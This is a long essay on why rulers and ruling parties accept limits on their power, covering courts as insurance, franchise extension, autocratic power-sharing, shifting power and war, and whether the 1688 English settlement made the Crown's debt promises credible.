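A fixed rule works best when breaking it could be disastrous and keeping it requires giving up fairly little, or when the actor could bully anyone with the power to release it from the rule. That favours narrow prohibitions on actions the actor could not undo. But an actor with serious doubts about its present values should be wary of making broad rules permanent, because they could lock in a disaster. It does better to let others revise them, as long as those people are reasonably reliable and able to refuse the actor's demands.

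Estimating p is hard because a corrupted actor will also say that it has learned something. A delay can help if the danger is a passing impulse. Elster describes a cocaine clinic in Denver where doctors could deposit a letter confessing their drug use and asking the authorities to revoke their medical licences. The clinic would post the letter if the doctor tested positive. Doctors could withdraw with two weeks' notice, and many gave notice, but all of them changed their minds before the two weeks were up.

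A delay protects much less against lasting corruption, because a ruler who has come to enjoy unlimited power will probably still enjoy it two weeks later. People who do not share his temptation need to decide whether to release him from his commitment, and he needs to appoint them early, while he still sees the danger and they can still say no.

The people a ruler relies on to hold him to a commitment need a reason to refuse him when he wants to break it. Lenders lose money and complain when a king breaks a loan agreement, but breaking a promise he made only to himself may harm nobody else. Norwegian law lets people commit themselves irreversibly to three weeks in a psychiatric institution, but doctors have only the right to keep them there, not a duty. Elster thinks the system would work only if patients could sue a hospital for releasing them early at their own request. A dominant ruler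 has no independent court in which to bring such a case, so he would have to give the power of refusal to people who would themselves lose something if he broke his commitment.

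## The case that ruling parties accept limits as insurance or to head off revolt

A ruling party that trusts its own judgement may still want limits on power, because it may doubt the judgement of whoever governs next. In the insurance explanation, a party creates a court or a bill of rights that restrains it in office because the same restraint will protect it in opposition. Ruling parties have also given up power to calm a rebellious public, to win over distrustful allies, or because they expected to keep winning under fairer rules.

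### Courts as insurance

Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, asked why politicians drafting a constitution would let judges strike down laws. He treats the drafting as the first stage of a game and an election, which the drafters may lose, as the second. If they lose, they can challenge the winners in a constitutional court. They should therefore want a court if the probability of losing, multiplied by the average harm they would suffer from losing, is greater than the harm of having judges they do not fully control.

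As an invented example, suppose holding office is worth 10 to a party with unlimited power and 8 to a party that must obey a court. Being out of office is worth 0 without a court's protection and 5 with it. If p is the chance of losing power, the party can expect 10(1 − p) without limits and 8(1 − p) + 5p with them. It does better with limits when p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

| Chance of losing power | Expected payoff without limits | Expected payoff with limits |
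|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.7 |
| 29% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 5.6 |

A party certain to stay in power would lose 2 by accepting limits and gain nothing. As Ginsburg writes, "Autocrats have no need for judicial review." Better protection hardly helps when p, the chance of losing office, is very small. If limits reduce the party's payoff by c in office and raise it by g out of office, the party benefits from accepting them only if p exceeds c/(c + g). With c at 2 and p at 1%, g would have to exceed 198, nearly twenty times the value of unlimited power.

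The threshold also depends on what happens to people who lose power. If they go to prison, g might be 18 instead of 5, and limits are worth accepting once p exceeds 10%. But the next government might ignore the court. If there is only an even chance that it will obey, g falls from 5 to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 44%. This is a particular problem for a dominant party, since anyone strong enough to replace it may be strong enough to ignore its judges.

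The theory predicts that parties will strengthen courts when they become less sure of winning. It also predicts that they will favor courts they could use from opposition, where outsiders can bring cases and no single office appoints all the judges. Ginsburg's French example fits well. De Gaulle was confident of winning elections when he shaped the constitution of the Fifth Republic. Its Constitutional Council could review laws only before they took effect, and only a few official bodies could bring cases. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose small party headed a coalition, gave minority groups in parliament the right to bring cases too.

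Judges also need later governments to obey them. A government that fears losing the next election has some reason to obey, because it may soon want the court's protection itself.

### Elites who entrench their preferences

The political scientist Ran Hirschl has a darker version of this theory. In *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (2004), he argues that courts gain power when this is useful to senior judges, influential economic interests, and political elites who are losing their hold on elections. In his account, the elites claim to support democracy while moving the policies they care about out of its reach.

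Hirschl's case against attributing bills of rights to principle rests largely on timing. Canada adopted its charter in 1982, New Zealand its bill of rights in 1990 and Britain its Human Rights Act in 1998, and none of them had recently changed its political regime. A general commitment to rights does not explain why they acted then and not a decade or two earlier. Nor does revulsion at the Second World War, which many scholars see as the source of bills of rights. Norway and Sweden have also protected individual freedoms well while showing little enthusiasm for American-style judicial review.

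Hirschl and Ginsburg both use Israel as an example. A secular elite of largely European origin had dominated its politics for decades, but by 1992 this elite faced a rising ultra-Orthodox party and mass immigration from the former Soviet Union. Secular politicians then passed two Basic Laws that protected civil rights and let the Supreme Court void legislation that conflicted with them. Ginsburg describes the laws as a way to protect the elite's values from future attack. Hirschl drew a similar conclusion in *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000), which covers Israel, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa.

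In Ginsburg's account, the elite gives up real power while in office, whereas in Hirschl's it may give up very little, because the judges mostly share its outlook. Ginsburg's condition allows for this, since a party with loyal judges gives up less for its insurance. But a court that agrees with its creators on everything important mainly binds their successors, as the religious government's Sunday-closing rule did. To tell whether a ruling party has limited itself, one therefore needs to know who picks the judges and whether they ever rule against the party.

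### Whether insecure governments have stronger courts

Ginsburg saw a way to test whether parties create courts as insurance or to reassure their rivals. The largest parties would create the strongest courts if they wanted to reassure their rivals, who would have the most to fear, but the weakest if they wanted insurance.

In each of 18 post-communist countries, he measured the gap in seat share between the two largest parties, generally at the first election after the new constitution. Where the gap was wider, courts tended to have fewer judges, shorter terms and less public access. Romania's gap was 59 percentage points, and its court had nine judges with six-year terms and heard no cases brought by citizens or ordinary courts. Russia's gap was 6 points, and its court had fifteen judges appointed for life and allowed access.

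Only the results for court size (t = −2.30) and for an index combining all three features (t = −2.47) were statistically significant. Some countries also fit the insurance argument poorly. Belarus had a lead of 3 points and no public access, while Armenia had a lead of 58 points and judges appointed for life. The sample was small, at eighteen countries, and the study used the election result to represent what the drafters expected, though they may not have foreseen it.

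Larger studies disagree about the insurance theory. *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2014) used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 and concluded that domestic electoral politics drove adoption. But *Explaining Constitutional Change*, a working paper on up to 100 countries between 1950 and 2005, found "only weak evidence" for the theory when it examined changes in the judicial independence that constitutions promised. Leaders' individual characteristics mattered more.

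Part of the trouble may be that researchers usually measured how likely governments were to lose power, but not how much their leaders would suffer if they did. Epperly and Zeng, in *The Demand for Insurance* (2025), combined the two. They multiplied a measure of political competition by one plus the share of a country's previous post-war leaders who had suffered imprisonment, exile or death after leaving office. In 1970 that share was over 60% in Venezuela, 12.5% in Costa Rica and zero in India.

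Their data cover more than 2,200 country-years in 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, and measure how independent courts were in practice. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined measure was associated with an increase in judicial independence of about one standard deviation. Independent courts might themselves prevent the punishment of former leaders, so causation could run the other way. Epperly and Zeng therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation in that measure that they could predict from oil production, foreign aid and the fate of leaders in neighbouring countries, and the result held. The method assumes that oil and aid affect courts only by keeping governments in office, which seems doubtful.

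Davis (2024), in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, applied the theory to autocracies between 1960 and 2010. Davis first used economic crises, civil unrest and the leader's age to estimate how likely each leader was to lose power in a given year. Davis then used this estimate to predict judicial independence, controlling for economic development and the age of the regime and its courts. Leaders at higher risk tended to have more independent courts. This finding qualifies Ginsburg's remark about autocrats, who can be insecure without facing an election.

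Such correlations do not establish that ruling parties accepted limits as insurance. A government that is likely to fall may also be too weak to control its judges, whether or not it wants their protection.

### The vote as a believable promise

Limits accepted as insurance make losing power less harmful, but in some cases the elite fears losing everything at once. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that European elites gave poorer people the vote because nothing less would have prevented a revolution.

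In their model, the rich govern, and the poor can overthrow them only in some periods. In those periods, the rich can tax themselves and share out the proceeds. But the poor know the payments will stop once the threat of revolt passes, so they may revolt anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. A poor person earns 10 a year, and redistribution would add 5. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but still leave each poor person with 12 a year from then on. Let q be the chance that revolt is feasible in any given year, and let the discount factor be 0.9. If the rich redistribute only in dangerous years, then at the start of a dangerous year this is worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of

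10 + 5 × [1 − 0.9(1 − q)]

This reaches 12 only if q is at least one third. If revolt is feasible less often than that, the poor will not settle for any promise they expect the rich to keep. They will accept the vote instead, because as the majority they can then set taxes themselves, which gives them 15 every year.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gives up power when the threat of revolt is serious but rare. If the public can threaten revolt most years, it can make the rich keep paying without having the vote. They suggest that this is why Germany, which had by far the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. The model also predicts an unusually deep concession, in which the elite gives new voters control over taxes and those voters enforce the bargain.

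British history offers a good deal of support for the idea that ruling parties reform to head off revolt. Serious riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed further reform several times, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. An economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866 followed. The Reform Act of 1867 expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency.

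The 1832 Act fits the model less well than Grey's speech suggests. It brought the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. In the model, extending the vote to part of the population has no value as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. They also say that changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class probably contributed, though they consider the threat of revolution the main reason for giving the vote to the poor.

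A more basic problem is that the model assumes nobody can take the vote away. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. In 1850 new restrictions disenfranchised 2.8 million men, and the following year Louis Napoleon staged a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties. If so, the vote becomes a credible commitment only after the new voters have had time to organise, and an elite that regains its strength before then may be able to withdraw it.

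### Supporters who can punish a leader together

Autocrats must also worry about their own allies. Someone fighting for power needs supporters, and usually has to promise them rewards that he can deliver only after he has won. By then he may no longer need their help. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that an absolute leader can therefore recruit only limited support, and that he does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down.

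Suppose a leader owes 10 to each of ten supporters. Losing any one of them would cost him 8, so he gains by cheating them one at a time. But if cheating one would make all ten desert him, he would lose his office, which is worth 200 to him. He then has no reason to cheat anyone, since even cheating all ten would save him only 100. The supporters can trust him because they meet, share information and would act together. This gives a leader reason to accept limits while he is still seeking power, when he most needs recruits.

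Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a dictator can reassure his allies by letting a ruling party control who gets government posts, but not by creating a legislature or court whose members he appoints. When the party controls the posts, an ally's career no longer depends on the dictator's favour.

*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) adds that autocracies are secretive, so allies often cannot tell whether the leader is keeping his side of the bargain. Parties, legislatures and advisory councils let them check. But Boix and Svolik argue that these bodies work only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Once the leader is too strong for that, these bodies may still meet but no longer restrain him.

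The existence of such bodies is therefore weak evidence of how limited a leader is. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) reviewed research on power-sharing and measured how often eight arrangements occurred in authoritarian regimes during and after the Cold War. The arrangements included legislatures, ruling parties, term limits, multi-party elections and cabinets drawn from several ethnic groups. The share of observations with a given arrangement ranged from 13% to 92%, depending on the arrangement and the period. Some were so common that many barely constrained rulers must have had them.

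Studies have found that regimes with an established ruling party last longer than military or personal dictatorships, and scholars often infer that the party restrains the leader. Meng's *Accessing the State* questions that inference. In Meng's model, institutions restrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state. Such access, unlike a seat in a powerless assembly, strengthens potential challengers and reduces the leader's discretion over jobs and money.

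A ruler who gives allies real power takes a risk, because allies who can punish a broken promise may also be able to seize power. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect. Suppose the state is worth 100, the ruler promises the allies 30, and they lose 10 by rebelling, whether or not they win. If their chance of winning is w, they can expect 100w − 10 from rebelling, which is more than the promised 30 when w is above 0.4.

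- If w is 0.1, rebellion is worth nothing to them, so the ruler can break the promise safely.
- If w is 0.4, rebellion is worth exactly 30, so they will stay loyal while he pays and rebel if he pays less.
- If w is 0.6, rebellion is worth 50, so they will rebel or demand more even if he keeps his word.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a ruler may refuse to share power even though sharing it would make his promises more believable. He may also share it and then work to weaken his allies again.

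### Conceding from strength in Taiwan

Fear of allies, voters or revolutionaries does not obviously explain why some parties relax their control while they are still strong. Taiwan's Kuomintang is the standard example. Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) recounts that the party ruled mainland China from 1928 until the communists defeated it in 1949. It then governed Taiwan under martial law for nearly four decades.

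In Taiwan, the Kuomintang at first dealt with the threat of revolt without giving up power. Its land reforms redistributed 24.6% of the land between 1949 and 1953. Ch'en Ch'eng, the governor at the time, explained that the villages were restless and the government feared the communists would exploit this. Acemoglu and Robinson think the resulting equality helped delay democracy, because people in a fairly equal society have less reason to revolt.

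In the 1980s the Kuomintang faced demands for reform and a growing Taiwanese-nationalist opposition, but there was little prospect of revolution. It lifted martial law in 1987 and later introduced contested national elections. Slater and Wong (2013), in *The Strength to Concede*, argue that an authoritarian ruling party aims to keep ruling and can accept free elections if it expects to win them. The party could point to decades of economic growth, and it won the first direct presidential election in 1996.

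In their later book, *From Development to Democracy*, Slater and Wong emphasise the party's confidence that it will win and that the country will remain stable. They expect a party to concede when it still has great advantages but has suffered setbacks suggesting that its dominance has peaked.

The payoffs from the insurance example illustrate this. Suppose the party has a 65% chance of keeping unlimited power by repression and will otherwise end up with nothing, so repression is worth 6.5. If it would have a 70% chance of winning fair elections, conceding is worth 7.1, so it should concede. If repression had an 80% chance of success, it would be worth 8, and the party should choose repression.

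Waiting can be a mistake, because the party may lose its popularity. If its chance of winning fair elections falls to 20%, conceding is worth only 5.6, and the party will resist unless its chance of surviving by repression has also fallen below 56%. This fits an argument by the political scientist Michael Miller, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), that leaders are most likely to democratise when it will change the balance of power least, because they are already weak or expect to be strong in a democracy.

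The theory predicts that a strong party will choose limits that leave it a good chance of governing, such as fair elections that it expects to win. It would be less willing to accept a ban on holding office. For elections to limit the party, voters and opposition parties must be able to make it accept a loss. Nobody may know whether they can while the party keeps winning, because it gives up little by respecting elections it wins.

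Taiwan is also Slater and Wong's clearest case. Democracy in Japan began under American occupation, so the ruling conservatives' choice was mainly whether to keep it. Singapore's ruling party has been about as successful as the Kuomintang but has not made a similar concession, and neither has China's. Strength may make a party less afraid to concede, but a party that already feels safe has little reason to do so. The Kuomintang's confidence proved only partly justified, since it lost the presidency in 2000 and handed it over to the opposition.

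## The case that limits hold only while others can enforce them

The Kuomintang could easily keep its promise to respect elections until 2000, when it lost the presidential election. Sceptics would say that the promise mattered less then than whether anyone could have stopped the party from staying in office. In their view, a limit does not bind an actor who can break it without consequences. They would add that a ruler who seems to limit his own power has usually faced people who could harm him, and that the terms he accepts reflect how strong they were at the time.

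This view can incorporate much of the other explanations, since lenders who can hide their money have power over a king, and so do allies who can rebel. But if power is defined so broadly that any reason to keep a promise counts as somebody else's power, the view becomes true by definition. It is testable if it predicts that a limit will fail once the people who can enforce it weaken, even if the law and the reasons for adopting it have not changed.

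### Bargains with the state

The economist Daron Acemoglu set out a version of the argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their deals will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever starts with the legal rights. Applied to politics, the theorem would imply that societies choose efficient policies whoever holds power, because the people who would gain from a better policy can pay the powerful to adopt it.

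Suppose a ruler takes 10 a year from an economy that produces 50. If he gave up power, people would invest more and the economy would produce 100. They could pay him a pension of 20 and still have twice as much left as before. But if he keeps his army, he can collect the pension and then take more, and if he gives it up, the citizens can stop paying. A court cannot help, because no higher power can enforce a ruling against the state. So he keeps power, and the economy still produces only 50.

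Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more of these than others or when using them meant redistributing political power. But experimenters can enforce commitments in a laboratory, and a ruler has nobody to do that.

The United States began with this problem. Under the Articles of Confederation, drafted in 1776–77, Congress decided what the war against Britain required and trusted the states to provide it. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) explains that each state gained by leaving the others to pay, and Congress could not punish those that did. Congress relied heavily on printing money, and by 1779 the continental dollar was worth only a twentieth of its face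 value in coin. In 1781 Congress asked for a 5% duty on imports as security for foreign loans. Changing the Articles required every state's consent, and Rhode Island effectively blocked the proposal.

James Madison later blamed a "mistaken confidence" in the states' honour and good faith. The states failed to pay even though they wanted to win the war, which is fairly good evidence for the sceptics. The Constitution of 1787 let the national government act directly on citizens, rather than relying on a more solemn promise from the states.

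### Citizens who have to act together

If no higher authority can enforce a state's limits, its citizens have to. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits only when it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens will react together when officials overstep. Citizens have different interests, so they may not agree on when to react.

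Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, starts from a simple society with one sovereign and two citizens. In an example with invented numbers, a ruler is about to take 3 from group A. Each group loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part. Group B has lost nothing so far, so it has to guess whether it will be next.

If B puts that chance at a quarter, it expects to lose 0.75 by standing aside, which is less than the 1 it would lose by resisting. B therefore stands aside, and A cannot win alone. If B puts the chance at a half, it expects to lose 1.5 by standing aside, so it would gain by resisting alongside A. But resisting saves B that 1.5 only if A resists too, and B loses the 1 either way, so it should resist only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A will. The ruler can also offer B a share of what he takes from A. Any share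 worth more than 0.5 will keep B from resisting, even if B is certain that A will resist.

James II's career looks a lot like this. His supporters went along while he shut the Whigs out of the towns, and he fell after he turned on his supporters too. On the sceptical reading, the settlement that followed reflects a rare moment when both groups acted together. North and Weingast concede that it took violence to reach that settlement, and add that the Crown nearly won.

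The political theorist Russell Hardin makes a milder sceptical argument in *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014). He rejects the comparison of a constitution to a contract, because no outsider enforces a constitution, and calls establishing one a massive act of coordination. Once a constitution has been stable for a while, people mostly go along with it because getting everyone to move to new rules at once would be very hard. Someone who ignores the rules often suffers for it even if nobody decides to punish him. For example, a minister who issues orders outside the usual procedure may find that clerks do not know whether to act on them and that banks will not release the money.

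A limit can outlast the balance of power that produced it partly because scattered citizens find it hard to organise a move to new rules. A ruler with an army and control of the news can organise one much more easily, so this difficulty is a weaker safeguard against dominant actors. It can also keep people obeying a tyrant.

### When power is about to shift

A promise is especially hard to believe when the actor making it is growing stronger, because the people who could enforce it today may be unable to do so when it falls due. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) used this idea to explain why states fight even though war destroys things they could have shared.

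In an invented example, two sides have a prize of 1 to divide in each of ten periods, and one side is declining. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.4 a period, minus a one-off loss of 0.1, for a total of 3.9. From the second period on, it will be so weak that fighting would win it only 0.05 a period, and the rising side will have no reason to offer more. Even if the rising side hands over the whole of the first prize, the declining side would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, so it fights now.

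Both sides could have done better. If the rising side could bind itself to hand over just over 0.32 in each of the nine later periods, on top of the first prize, the declining side would get as much as it could by fighting. The rising side would keep about 6.1, more than the 6 it could expect from a war in which it suffered no losses. It would willingly make this promise, but the declining side would not believe it, because by the second period the rising side could break it with almost no loss.

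Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives a general condition. Bargaining must break down at some point if one side's fallback, meaning what it can secure without an agreement, grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the rising side's fallback grows by 2.55, from 6 to 8.55, while peace saves only 0.1.

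Speed matters more here than the size of the decline. Suppose the share that the declining side could win by fighting falls by 0.04 each period, from 0.4 in the first to 0.04 in the tenth. Fighting is worth 3.9 in the first period and 3.14 in the second, so the declining side loses 0.76 by waiting, which the rising side can give it out of the first prize. The rising side then gives it 0.68 out of the second prize and less out of each later one. The two sides never fight, even though the declining side ends up slightly weaker than in the first example.

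Powell notes that fighting is more likely in hard times, when there is less to hand over, and that access to credit or foreign aid can reduce the risk. The risk depends on how much the rising side can deliver before power shifts in its favor. An actor that expects to become dominant will therefore find it easier to reassure others by giving them something of value now than by promising it for later.

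A penalty that deters an actor today may be trivial to it once it has grown far stronger. This power shift problem applies to any promise. In the earlier example, property worth 50 was enough to reassure the ruler's lenders, but it would not reassure them if he were about to become a hundred times richer. A first mover in AI could be in much the same position.

Powell is cautious about how often this happens, because the shifts in the model have to be large and a side that sees its decline coming can often slow it by spending more on arms. He thinks the best statistical evidence comes from American state politics. Rui de Figueiredo studied parties that controlled a state legislature but expected to lose it, and that usually held the governorship. The evidence supported his prediction that they would give the governor a veto over individual spending items, which makes their policies harder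 to undo. But a change of a few seats can suddenly shift power in a legislature only because everyone accepts majority rule, so this evidence is of little use for understanding places with weak institutions.

For those places, Powell cites Fearon and David Laitin's close study of 30 civil wars, picked at random from 139 that had started since 1945. Wars tended to end after a change in foreign support for one side, and most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war. That fits the theory, though Powell calls the importance of shifting power an open question.

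### How limits can create their own enforcers

The main reply to the sceptics is that, although somebody has to enforce a limit, the limit itself can make the enforcers stronger.

In the example of the two groups, B resists only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A will. If a charter forbids the king to tax without Parliament's consent and he does it anyway, both groups can see that he has crossed the line, and each knows that the other can see it. The charter gives neither group more soldiers, but if it raises B's confidence that A will resist from 50% to 80%, B will resist. A ruler who expects B to resist will leave A alone.

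In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) base their account of law on enforcement by ordinary people. People can punish wrongdoers by refusing to deal with them or damaging their reputations, but they need a shared standard for what deserves punishment. In their model, this works only if the rules are stable, open, clear and general. A rule that the king must govern reasonably, for example, would mostly lead people to argue about what counts as reasonable. They also note that two decades of efforts to build the rule of law in poor and former communist countries have largely failed, which suggests that copying a constitution from a place where it works is not enough.

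The American election of 1800 may be a case of citizens uniting to enforce a constitutional limit. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, Weingast writes that Madison and Jefferson thought the Constitution had failed because of how the Federalists were using their power. Enough Federalist voters agreed that their party had overstepped, and they helped vote out President John Adams. In the terms of the example, B acted although A was the target. But voters can turn against a president for many reasons, so the result alone doesn't prove that the Constitution swayed them.

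Legal limits can also influence the people who carry out a ruler's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, observe that rulers depend on administrators. An administrator who receives an illegal order may fear punishment after the ruler loses power, and will also wonder whether colleagues will obey. A law can affect both concerns by identifying which orders might later lead to a trial and by giving each administrator a reason to expect the others to hesitate. It will deter administrators much less if they think the ruler will never lose power, and it hardly constrains a ruler who can govern without them.

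Limits can also give a ruler's opponents organisation and money. After 1688 kings had to keep calling Parliament to renew taxes, so their critics met regularly. The Bank of England brought the Crown's lenders into a single organisation. North and Weingast cite the historian Macaulay's observation that this created a strong instrument of the Whig party. Such elites may still want a fairly strong state. Ertürk (2019) notes in *Elite Collective Agency and the State* that they have to deter the state from abusing its power but also rely on it to discipline defectors among themselves.

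A ruler may refuse an arrangement that he expects to strengthen his rivals. Powell describes a model by James Robinson in which a ruler blocks investments that would enrich the country because they would also help outsiders organise against him. The ruler prefers a large share of a poor economy to a likely loss of power in a richer one. By the same reasoning, a ruler who expects a parliament or a bank to become a rival should accept it only if he has little choice or badly needs what it offers, as William needed money for his war.

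The reply is therefore more convincing about why limits last than about why rulers accept them. It also requires the ruler's opponents to already have some strength. A clear rule helped A and B because each could expect the other to resist, and together they could win. It would not protect them from a ruler strong enough to defeat them both even if they resisted together.

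## Whether the settlement after 1688 made the English government's promises believable

North and Weingast's main evidence that the settlement made the government's promises believable is that government debt grew nearly seventeenfold in nine years, while the rate on new long-term loans eventually fell from 14% to 3%. Economic historians have since re-examined the loans, the returns on private property and the laws of the settlement. Much of the original argument now looks weaker, though the growth of long-term public debt is still hard to explain without some change in what lenders believed.

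### Interest rates and private returns

In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) studied British government borrowing from 1690 to 1790. Interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. They moved with Dutch rates, so some of the changes probably had causes outside Britain. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well, and its debt per head stayed below Holland's until about 1780. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

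Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, quotes a similar comparison by the historian Stephan Epstein. In the early 1690s the English Crown still had to offer 10% on short-term loans, while the Dutch Republic could offer 3 to 3.75% on long-term loans, Venice 4 to 5% and France 5%. No parliament restrained Louis XIV, so if low rates came from limits on rulers, he should not have been able to offer half of what William did. But the rate a king offers may not show how much people will lend him at that rate, and France defaulted in 1715.

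Rates in London were also falling well before the revolution. The Corporation of London, which governed the City, borrowed from about 1,200 people between 1638 and 1683, relying mostly on its reputation. According to its account books, it paid about 7.5% in 1640 and 4% by 1681, roughly the same as Amsterdam. The national government did not borrow that cheaply until the 1720s. This gap is good evidence that the Crown had a credit problem of its own. After Charles II stopped payment in 1672, investors discounted his defaulted debt at about 15%, while the City could borrow at 6% or less. Lenders can misjudge a borrower, however, and the City itself defaulted in 1683.

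North and Weingast also made a wider claim, that private property became safer. Gregory Clark tested it in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996). People who fear confiscation demand higher returns to invest, so returns should have fallen if property had become safer. Clark looked at returns on the land, houses, tithes and private bonds that charities held between 1540 and 1837, and found no such fall after 1688.

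Cox replies that a greedy king would probably not have targeted charities first. The property most at risk was the kind investors had to get from the state, such as the right to build a toll road or improve a river. Road and river work sped up after the settlement, with investors completing about as much between 1695 and 1709 as they had between 1604 and 1688. Legislative initiatives in Parliament also succeeded more often, at a rate of 59% between 1701 and 1715, compared with at most 30% under Charles II and James II.

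In this reply, Cox gives up much of the original claim by accepting that the revolution did little for the enforcement of ordinary property rights. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, argues that wealthy landowners had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century. The obstacle to commerce was inheritance rules that stopped many of them from selling or mortgaging their estates. They needed Parliament to change property rights more than they needed it to promise to leave those rights alone, and it made most of these changes after 1750. A parliament that met every year could also threaten property. Hodgson cites the historian Julian Hoppit's example of hereditary courts and offices, which their owners could sell or bequeath until the state began phasing them out in the early eighteenth century.

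### How much of the settlement was new

If the laws passed after 1688 made the government more trustworthy, they should have contained something new. In *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, Murrell (2009) went through the Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Act of Settlement of 1701 clause by clause. He concluded that each clause was either already part of effective law by 1688 or did not survive as a workable constitutional rule. He also tested more than fifty social and economic data series for sudden changes and found that the whole second half of the seventeenth century was a period of change, in which the years just after 1688 did not stand out.

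Murrell thinks England came closer to bankruptcy between 1690 and 1715 than in 1672, when Charles II stopped payment, yet the later governments never declared a moratorium. He argues that Charles and Parliament disagreed about what kind of state England should be, and that repudiating debt was one tactic in that dispute. After 1688, king and Parliament were close enough in their views that neither had much use for it. Cox similarly sees the default of 1672 as part of Charles's plan to escape Parliament's control over his finances, since he had already signed a secret treaty with Louis XIV. On this view, lenders were safer after the revolution mainly because the king no longer wanted to rule alone.

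Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, also deny that the settlement rewrote the rules, but they think the revolution changed a great deal in practice. Parliament had already tried to supervise royal finances in 1624, 1644 and 1677. After 1688, ministries drawn from political parties began to make policy, which had previously been the work of the king's private advisers. The Whigs dominated these ministries and had a programme for modernising the economy. Pincus and Robinson think this mattered more than any solution to a commitment problem. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) is more sceptical. It argues that the settlement was neither innovative nor a compromise, and that it resulted from the rise of agrarian capitalism and of elites who did not depend on royal favours for their income.

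Cox accepts that many of the rules had precedents but argues that looking at them one by one could miss their combined effect, because his point about the weakest link applies here too. A king could escape Parliament's control by packing it with supporters, finding enough money to govern without it, or crushing it with an army, and the settlement was the first to obstruct all three at once.

The list would also miss the change that Cox thinks mattered most to lenders, because Parliament never wrote it down as a general rule.

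### Parliament's veto over new debt

In 1682 the House of Commons resolved that anyone who lent to the Crown without Parliament's authority was an enemy of Parliament. Members feared that a king who could borrow on his own would spend the money as he liked and leave Parliament to repay the loans. William resisted sharing control of long-term borrowing until 1693, when he badly needed money for his war and part of his tax income was about to expire.

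An act from the start of William and Mary's reign shows how the veto worked. It let them borrow up to £370,000 against a new tax, at no more than 6% interest. People could still legally lend more, but they would get no official order for repayment and would have to wait behind everyone who had lent within the limit. Few would want to lend on those terms, so Parliament did not have to forbid other loans.

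Cox examined the tax laws of these years to see how much borrowing Parliament authorised.

| Reign and years | Loans authorised by Parliament per year, as a share of Crown income |
|---|---|
| Charles II, 1672–84 | 5.1% |
| James II, 1685–88 | 5.3% |
| William and Mary, 1688–90 | 74.8% |
| William III, 1699–1700 | 46.4% |

War explains only part of the increase. Parliament authorised no loans during Charles's war with the Dutch in 1672–74, and it still authorised large ones in 1699–1700, when England was at peace. These figures measure Parliament's control and are only indirect evidence of how much lenders trusted the government. Parliamentary control and lenders' trust may have gone together, though, since in 1672 Charles defaulted on the loans he had raised on his own authority but not on those Parliament had approved.

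Long-term debt backed by taxes is better evidence of trust than short-term debt, because the Stuarts had always been able to get some short-term loans but nobody had voluntarily lent to them long-term. Long-term debt was zero until 1693, then reached £1.2 million in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715. Short-term debt grew about fivefold by 1695.

This is also Cox's answer to the evidence on interest rates. A lender who distrusts a king can charge him more, but that gives the king more reason to default, as when the ruler in the earlier example owed 133 instead of 110. It is safer to lend him less, or for a shorter time, which economists call credit rationing. If lenders mostly rationed credit to the Stuarts, an increase in the Crown's credibility would first raise the amount they were willing to lend. Comparing rates can be misleading, because there is no rate for a loan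 that nobody would make. The 13.5% that the government paid on long-term debt in 1694 was high compared with Dutch rates, but James II could not have borrowed long-term at any rate he would have accepted. By 1699 the cost had fallen to 8.5%.

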